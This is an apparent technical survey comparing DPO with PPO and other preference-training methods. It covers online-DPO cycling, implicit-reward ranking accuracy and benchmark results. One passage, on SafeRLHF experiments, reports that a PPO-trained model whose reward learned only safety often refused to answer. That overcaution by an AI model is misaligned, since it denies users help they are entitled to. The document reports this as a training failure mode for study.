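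When preferences form a cycle, repeated rounds may never settle. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability ½ + a. The original reference policy gives each response a third of the time. If every pair is equally common in the data, DPO stays there. Now let a share λ of the sampled responses come from the latest policy and the rest from the uniform distribution. If the policy happens to favour response 1, more comparisons involve response 1, which response 3 usually beats. The next policy shifts towards response 3, then towards response 2, and so on. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO keeps circling instead of returning to equal probabilities if

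α² + (16a²/3)(λ/β)² > 1.

With win rates of 70% (a = 0.2), a fixed reference policy (α = 0) and fully fresh responses (λ = 1), circling occurs whenever β is below 0.46. At β = 0.1, drawing 22% of the responses from the latest policy is enough to cause it. If the reference fully follows the policy, circling occurs at any β.

Mixing in older data and keeping a fixed reference both help stability, though the general stability guarantee is very conservative. For four responses and a uniform source of older data, it requires β above 7.9 even if only 10% of the responses are fresh and the reference never changes.

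Chen and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. Their main experiments used IPO, with four responses per prompt and 3,000 rounds. Following the latest policy more closely produced wider swings on cyclic preferences and less variety on ordered ones. They trained no language models, and the cycles arose partly because they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. Even so, only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences they kept were cyclic, so collapse, which requires only a consistent order, is probably the more common risk.

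### The cost of fresh labels

Each round of online DPO needs labels for newly sampled responses. With the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, one new pair per prompt in each of three rounds would take 93,000 labels. That is more than half as many as the 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The labellers would also have to finish each batch before training could continue.

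Developers therefore usually use a reward model for labelling, as Shi, Zhou and Du did, which brings back the component that DPO was designed to avoid. The guarantees then apply to the reward model's scores. Online DPO approaches the regularised optimum for those scores, and more rounds cannot correct mistakes in them. If developers trained the reward model on the original pairs, the new labels contain no new human judgements, as Swamy and colleagues' information argument implies. Only fresh human labels can reveal that the reward model is wrong about the policy's new responses.

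## How well DPO's implicit reward ranks new responses

If DPO finds π∗, its implicit reward differs from the true reward only by a constant for each prompt, so it should correctly rank any two responses to a prompt, including responses that nobody compared during training. Researchers can check this on held-out pairs without knowing the true reward. The result also matters for the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that RLHF's policy is the best in its class for the reward model's scores, while DPO's policy is the best for its own implicit reward. With exact optimisation and the same policy class, any difference between the two policies comes from a difference between the two rewards.

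A poor ranking is stronger evidence that DPO has missed the reward-maximising policy than a good ranking is that DPO has found it, because implicit rewards can order responses correctly and still get the size of the differences wrong. Suppose the true reward of one response is higher than another's by 1, and its implicit reward is higher by 5. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is then too large by a factor of about 10^17.

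If the true rewards in every pair differed by 1, even the true reward would agree with only 73% of single labels. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another, so it is most informative to compare DPO's accuracy with that of a reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Two measures of a correct ranking

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. A pair whose ratio is unchanged counts as half. This is the accuracy of the implicit reward, since β log(π/π_ref) is higher for the preferred response exactly when the policy has increased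 that ratio.

The earlier example, with β = 3 and a poor, a fair and a good response, shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Pair | Better-to-worse ratio under π_ref | Better-to-worse ratio under π∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and poor | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Good and fair | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Good and poor | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Every ratio has risen, so contextual preference accuracy, measured against the true order, is 100%. Ranking accuracy is zero because every ratio is still below 1. This policy is π∗ itself, so low ranking accuracy does not prove that DPO has failed to recover π∗.

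Wills and colleagues prove that DPO's contextual preference accuracy falls short of the best attainable accuracy by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. This bound can be loose. In the earlier example, where the preferences put three responses in a consistent order but did not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the excess loss was 0.0056. The bound allows a shortfall of 10.6 percentage points, although DPO's solution ranked every pair correctly.

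### Ranking accuracy in released models

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of four released models: Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. On most datasets, the models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

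On test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy was slightly worse than guessing, and DPO made little difference. Tulu 2 scored 46.7% before DPO and 46.1% after it, and Zephyr scored 46.2% before and 46.5% after. Length is a likely reason for the low accuracy, because annotators often prefer the longer and therefore less probable response. With an adjustment for length, accuracy rose to between 50.9% and 52.5%.

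Chen and colleagues then calculated how well π∗ would do. If a share α of people prefer one response to another, the closed form gives

π∗(preferred)/π∗(rejected) = [π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

They estimated α from AlpacaFarm validation data, in which several people had judged each pair, and tried a range of values for β. The median idealised accuracy was 99% for Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 2, and 93% for Gemma, while the models' actual accuracies were 40% to 42%. With the length adjustment, the idealised medians were 73% to 98% and the actual accuracies 53% to 54%.

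The idealised figures are probably too high. When all the annotators of a pair agreed, Chen and colleagues set α just below 1, but a few annotators will often agree even when the wider population is divided. Suppose 88% of people prefer a response and the calculation uses 99.9%. With β = 0.1, the last factor in the formula becomes about 10^30 instead of 5 × 10^8, enough to overturn almost any ranking by the reference policy. Yang and colleagues' calculation for another model, described earlier, used rewards that were probably too small and implied that π∗ would rank only 54.5% of pairs correctly. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how strong people's preferences are. The gap also includes ordinary generalisation error, since the released models probably did not train on these validation pairs.

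Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the reference policy. Let c be the logarithm of π_ref(rejected)/π_ref(preferred), so c is positive when the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly. They prove that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. With c = 50, it must fall to 0.007.

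They tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" concludes that DPO's objective is badly suited to ranking responses accurately. That is true, but even the regularised optimum keeps the wrong order when the reference policy outweighs the reward. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the worse response a log-probability 50 higher than the better one, the optimum corrects the order only if the true reward difference exceeds 5, meaning that more than 99.3% of people prefer the better response. Since each pair has only one label, we cannot tell which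 of the uncorrected rankings are mistakes.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Scoring the implicit reward instead of the policy's raw probabilities removes this problem. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward, although their initial results suggested that DPO and PPO policies generalised about equally well. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the rewards directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both with DPO and as explicit reward models, on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's data or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

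| Training data | Own dataset: reward model | Own dataset: DPO | Other datasets: reward model | Other datasets: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Anthropic | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, neither DPO's implicit reward nor the reward model ranks responses consistently better. On unfamiliar data, the reward model was ahead in all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report an average loss of 3% and a maximum of 7% for DPO across out-of-distribution settings. Shi and colleagues found that reward models did better than DPO with only 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, so the even result on familiar data may depend on having enough comparisons.

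These tests change the prompts and responses together, so Lin and colleagues also changed them separately, using Gemma-2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate in both.

The gap looks much larger on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size, ranked 70.0%. But the two models were trained on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

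### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each method calculates a reward. A reward model applies one set of weights to the hidden state at the end of a response, a vector that represents the whole text. Suppose training changes only those weights. One step on a pair then changes the score of a new response in proportion to

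⟨h(new), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩,

where h is the hidden state and the angle brackets denote an inner product. If hidden states capture meaning, a new response that means much the same as the preferred one gains reward, even if it shares no words with it.

DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of individual tokens. When training changes only the weights that turn hidden states into token probabilities, the change in a new response's reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the inner product of the two corresponding hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens.

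Suppose "good" and "great" each have a probability of one half at some point in both the preferred response and a new response, and the preferred response uses "good". The coefficient is +0.5 if the new response also uses "good" and −0.5 if it uses "great". So when the hidden states are similar, training on "good" lowers the reward of "great", even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

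Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for one-token responses. If DPO and a reward model can both fit the training data and the hidden states stay fixed, DPO's implicit reward ranks pairs of tokens that were absent from training with exactly 50% accuracy, because the reward difference between two such tokens never changes. The reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. Real training does change hidden states, and the earlier experiments on likelihood displacement showed that this can shift the probabilities of tokens outside the training pair. The theorem therefore identifies a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure its strength.

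Their controlled experiment trained every layer of four small models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. The reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the reward models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. A score that far below 50% means that training had systematically pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as expected from the negative coefficients.

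### Where implicit rewards do as well or better

Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. For one set of tests, they trained on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For another, they trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The table shows average accuracy.

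| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards win by about 10 points in the third row. The methods tie in the last row only because neither did much better than guessing. Reliance on wording explains why implicit rewards lose on paraphrases, but not why they would win on a new subject. Razin and colleagues leave open whether there are cases where implicit rewards consistently win.

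Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the implicit reward's advantage on maths and code is not dependable. They tested Gemma-2B on these subjects using the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. After training on UltraFeedback, the reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, the opposite of Razin and colleagues' result. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the reward model 62.0%. The two studies also differ on familiar data. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, while Lin and colleagues found one of less than 2. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each method, so part of the gap may depend on training settings.

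The implicit reward also did about as well as the reward model when Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward might rank responses badly because its model also has to generate text, and generating good responses is harder than recognising them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. On new networks, the implicit reward identified the correct route 99.3% of the time and the reward model 98.0%, although the DPO-trained model never generated a correct route.

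This is possible because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. Suppose the reference policy generates a correct route once in a trillion responses. With β = 1, the implicit reward can be 1 higher for every correct route than for every incorrect one, even though the trained policy's chance of generating a correct route rises to only about 2.7 in a trillion.

Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap proposed by Swamy and colleagues may explain differences between the trained policies, but they reject it as the reason implicit rewards rank pairs less accurately. Results on the Hamiltonian task support their view, but the task leaves little room for paraphrase, so it would not reveal the weakness they consider responsible.

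They also tested whether two technical differences explained the gap. A reward model usually uses only the final hidden state, while an implicit reward uses every token, and only the implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. The gap remained when reward models used all the hidden states and when implicit rewards omitted the reference policy.

### A test with known preferences

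In all these experiments, the true probability that people prefer one response to another is unknown. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) avoided this problem in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* by treating the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. They used these scores to relabel Anthropic's data according to the Bradley-Terry model, then trained smaller Pythia models, some with DPO and others as reward models, using the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

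The reward models came closer than DPO's implicit reward to the true preference probabilities, and they were better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated responses. The second result is more reliable because the printed formula for the implicit reward omits β. If the calculation also omitted it, a predicted win rate of 73% at β = 0.1 would have become 99.995%, making DPO look badly overconfident in the comparison of probabilities. The omission could not change which response has the highest implicit reward.

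Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The implicit reward memorised the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the implicit reward is more flexible because its output layer has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary. This would help explain why it needs more data, since a more flexible model can fit more of the noise in individual labels. However, the rest of the network is the same in both cases and large enough to memorise a great deal, so the reward model may have learned more slowly at the shared learning rate.

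### Accurate rankings and good responses

Accuracy on pairs is weak evidence about responses outside those pairs. In the earlier example where people compared A with B but never with C, a policy could correctly rank A above B and still produce C 90% of the time, even if C was bad. Wills and colleagues warn that high contextual preference accuracy does not establish that generated text has improved, because accuracy can be high even when likelihood displacement occurs.

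Chen and colleagues saw a similar split between ranking accuracy and win rate while training a Pythia 2.8B model. They measured win rate by how often GPT-4 favoured the model's responses to 500 training prompts. Both measures rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still improving at that stage, so a developer who used either test loss or ranking accuracy to decide when to stop would have trained past the policy with the highest win rate.

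*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), which studies language models that judge responses in writing, reports that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed test data need not be the best one for training a policy. In one run with a specially trained judge that reasons before answering, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Razin and colleagues note that the spread of scores matters as well as their order, since reinforcement learning makes slow progress when responses receive nearly equal rewards. Their reward models separated responses more widely than the implicit rewards did, relative to the overall spread of each model's scores.

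Even so, the accuracy gap can affect what models write. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on its own responses, using either a reward model or DPO's implicit reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the original pairs, without generating any new responses, but mixed the labels with a reward model's predicted probabilities. Its average win rate, measured by the reward they treated as the truth, was 68.0%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary DPO. The policy was worse when the probabilities came from an implicit reward instead.

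## Trained policies compared: DPO against PPO

Since 2023, researchers have compared DPO and PPO directly by training the same model with each and seeing which writes better responses. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because the two methods rarely differ only in their loss. PPO also generates new responses during training, often uses extra prompts, and sometimes receives a reward that no set of preference pairs could supply.

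### The first tests, in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the result was. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs, always in favour of the more positive text. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and some simpler methods at various settings, and recorded each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps.

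A method's reward-KL frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO's frontier was above PPO's at every KL divergence. It was also above the frontier of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, without a reward model.

This last result is stronger evidence about PPO than about DPO. For any given KL divergence, the policy with the highest possible reward is the regularised optimum for some β, which PPO should find when it has the true reward. No method can beat that policy, so PPO must have stopped well short of it, even though the researchers had normalised its rewards and tuned it further.

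"Direct Preference Optimization" compares the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. Both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO held up much better. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

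People also compared the two methods' summaries directly, and 58% of 272 responses favoured DPO. GPT-4 favoured DPO 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but 47% of the time when they did not. Because the wording of the instructions changed which method won, the 4-point lead in the main test is not very secure.

In the third task, dialogue, they did not train their own PPO policy. They tried a public PPO model but could not get it to do better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well as this substitute.

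### How much PPO's settings matter

Xu and colleagues suspected that poor settings had held PPO back. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one after another. The table shows results on APPS, a set of programming problems, and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The APPS columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

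| | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

An advantage is how much a result exceeds the value function's prediction. Normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, so an unusual batch does not cause an outsized update. Larger batches, of 512 responses by default, average out more noise. With a moving reference, the reference policy slowly moves towards the policy being trained.

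On code, basic PPO did much worse than no further training, so a researcher who tried only that version would have concluded that PPO does not work. On dialogue, all four versions did about equally well. The strength of the penalty, β, mattered more there. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, not far above DPO's 0.611.

As in repeated rounds of DPO, the moving reference also weakens the penalty, which may account for part of the last version's gain.

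### Dialogue and safety

With the better settings, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42%, tied 28% and lost 30% against DPO. With human judges, PPO won 45%, tied 26% and lost 29%. Against iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that uses a reward model's labels, PPO won 36%, tied 36% and lost 28%.

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. The scores from the separate reward model are firmer evidence. They were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so generating new responses, as iterative DPO does, removed more than half of the difference between DPO and PPO.

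On the second dataset, SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The table shows results for two starting models, both trained on all the pairs. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Starting model | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness |
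|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Fine-tuned on safe responses as well | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |

PPO does much better than DPO in both rows. The extra fine-tuning, which made the compared responses more typical of the reference policy, raised DPO's safety by 16 points. PPO did almost as well without the extra fine-tuning as with it.

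The gap is smaller in the paper's main results, where 95.8% of DPO's responses and 99.5% of PPO's were safe, but the two runs were set up differently. DPO's figures match a run that had the extra fine-tuning and used only pairs in which exactly one response was safe, while PPO's match the run with neither the fine-tuning nor the filtering. When the researchers filtered PPO's pairs in the same way, its share of safe responses fell to 94.9% and its helpfulness score to −8.04, compared with −2.86 for DPO. With those pairs, the reward model learned only about safety, and PPO often refused to answer.

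This result is an exception to Xu and colleagues' statement that PPO did better in every experiment, although DPO apparently kept the benefit of the extra fine-tuning. It also shows how PPO can fail when the preference pairs are one-sided, because a stronger optimiser goes further in maximising a narrow reward.

Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safe responses after three rounds, so fresh responses closed the safety gap. A gap in helpfulness remained, with iterative DPO scoring −2.96 after the fourth round.

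### Code, where tests supply the reward

The largest differences were on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, Code Llama 34B generated 1,000 programs. The researchers ran these on the example tests in the problem statement and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The model solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning, none after DPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO.

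PPO had a great advantage here because it learned from test results instead of preferences. It received a reward whenever a program passed all the tests, so it had no reward model whose errors it could exploit. DPO learned from the correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, and after one pass over them it produced many meaningless fragments of code. This resembles likelihood displacement, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it.

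On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes. This result is harder to dismiss because the starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and the same tests used to reward PPO determined which were correct.

| APPS, introductory problems | Fine-tuned model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
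| Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Accurate labels on the model's own programs were therefore not enough to make DPO work, though the DPO and PPO runs still differed in other ways. When all five programs failed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which reintroduced text that the model would rarely write. They also trained DPO for only one pass, because its performance had deteriorated, but trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the best checkpoint. PPO did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model.

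None of these policies was close to the regularised optimum. PPO's reward was 10 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.1. For a fixed reference policy, the closed form implies that π∗ would multiply the odds of a correct program by e^100, so it would solve nearly every problem that the reference policy could solve even rarely.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8 on these benchmarks.

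The data made the largest difference. When DPO was run separately on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The number of pairs explained little of this range. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0, and training on Anthropic's dataset, which has 17 times as many, gave 58.1. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates each response on several qualities. Averaging those ratings gave 61.0, while using a single overall rating of the same responses gave 60.3.

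To compare the algorithms, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. They reduced the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The difference is statistically significant but small. Choosing UltraFeedback over Anthropic's dialogues raised scores by more than four times as much.

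The gaps on some individual skills were larger than the average gap. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, perhaps because its models more often worked through problems step by step. DPO was ahead by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. With the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7.

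When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, replacing the 13-billion-parameter version with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs raised the gain on the benchmarks with long answers from 5.8 points to 10.3. Most of this improvement did not carry over to the policy trained with PPO. Its average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, largely because its accuracy on school mathematics went from 53% to 58%.

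Extra prompts helped PPO only when they closely matched the test. PPO scored 62% on the mathematics benchmark, up from 46% before preference training, when it used the larger reward model and unlabelled prompts from the benchmark's training set. But mixing mathematics and coding prompts into the general set lowered the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4. DPO cannot use unlabelled prompts unless someone generates and labels pairs of responses for them.

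The pattern was similar with Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. These scores contradict a sentence in the paper that says DPO did better than PPO on this model.

### How far both methods fall short of the optimum

These experiments rank the two methods against each other, but they do not show how close either comes to the best possible policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out a way to measure this. Their formula gives the increase in average reward from the reference policy to the regularised optimum π_r for a reward r:

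β[KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)].

The gain in average reward from π_ref to π_r follows from the rearranged closed form, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Averaging this over responses from π_r and subtracting its average over responses from π_ref cancels log Z(x) and leaves β times the sum of KL(π_r‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π_r). In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response and β = 1, these divergences are 0.32 and 0.33, so the average reward rises by 0.65, from 0.70 to 1.35.

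We can find the reward of π_r without training it by generating many responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and weighting each by exp(r/β). The same samples give the KL divergence of π_r from the reference policy. Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces out the highest reward that any policy could achieve at each KL divergence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated this limit using 10,000 responses per prompt for two tasks, safety with Zephyr-7B and Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B. They trained 13 to 18 policies per method on each task. Besides DPO and PPO, they tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value function. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows each method's largest gain in reward within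 the range of KL divergence that the calculation covers.

| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best of N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

On safety, PPO achieved 75% of the possible gain and DPO 61%. On summaries, both achieved a little over half. PPO's figure for summaries may be too high, because its two best runs were so noisy that the researchers left them out of their main comparison, and the next best run gained only 0.187.

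The scoring favours PPO and GRPO because the table reports the learned reward model's score, which those two methods were trained to maximise. DPO was trained only on the preference pairs used to fit that reward model. If DPO's implicit reward was closer to people's real preferences on some responses, that would lower its score in the table.

That explanation does not apply to PPO and GRPO, which still missed a quarter or more of the available reward. Some of the shortfall may come from limits on what the network can represent, and some from having to generalise to new prompts, since the theoretical limit allows a separate solution for each prompt. Whatever the cause, the theorems compare DPO with exact RLHF, which nobody runs in practice. Best-of-N sampling comes much closer to the theoretical limit, but near the upper end of the range it needed almost 10,000 responses per query.

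DPO's gain on safety also depended on tuning. With β = 0.01, it was 1.69 at the lowest learning rate and about 0.52 at a rate ten times higher. With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, the learning rate mattered much less, and gains stayed between 1.32 and 1.52.

### DPO with fresh samples against reinforcement learning

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used small, older models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of open models, compares different ways of training separate copies of one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and Multi-IF extends this to conversations with several turns.

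| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning, although its feedback was less exact. In reinforcement learning, a program checked whether each response met the stated constraints, and the benchmarks score responses the same way. In online DPO, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a language model, without running the constraint checks, judged how well each one served the request.

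This contrasts with Xu and colleagues' results on code, where iterative DPO failed even with test results as labels. Instruction following is probably easier to improve with preference pairs, because a fine-tuned model already follows most instructions correctly and its responses include both successes and failures. The reinforcement learning run also covered more skills. Its prompts included programming tasks and 100,000 mathematics problems, and only 80,000 were for instruction following. The comparison therefore shows that online DPO can match reinforcement learning on instruction following, but not that it is the better method for the same effort.

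Offline DPO did not improve the IFEval score. Offline and online DPO used the same loss, so the 6-point difference between them must come from the responses and their labels. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two, because online DPO received both new responses and new labels.

Two other recent comparisons add little. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained small models with several methods and scored them in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing. It reports averages of 6.45 for DPO, 6.36 for GRPO and 6.23 for PPO on Llama-3.2-3B, and 4.70, 4.69 and 4.94 on SmolLM-3B. Without this training the models scored 6.33 and 4.84, so no method changed the scores much, and the results cannot be used to rank the methods. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a statistics assistant, dropped GRPO because its results varied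 too much with the settings, and chose DPO instead. But its best DPO model started from a later fine-tuned version than the GRPO models did.

### DPO in current open training recipes

Developers of open models now tend to use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from a check such as comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's training followed the same order, while Apertus 1.5's training put reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage.

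*Olmo 3* (2025), written by the model's developers, reports that all three training stages consistently improved its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came directly after supervised fine-tuning. In this recipe, DPO partly serves to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so comparing the two only as alternatives leaves out some of DPO's value.

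For Apertus 1.5, DPO mainly improved response style. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval, with answers averaging 253 tokens. After online DPO, it scored 59.4, with answers averaging 495 tokens, while its results on two instruction benchmarks changed by less than a point. Judges often favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the AlpacaEval gain.

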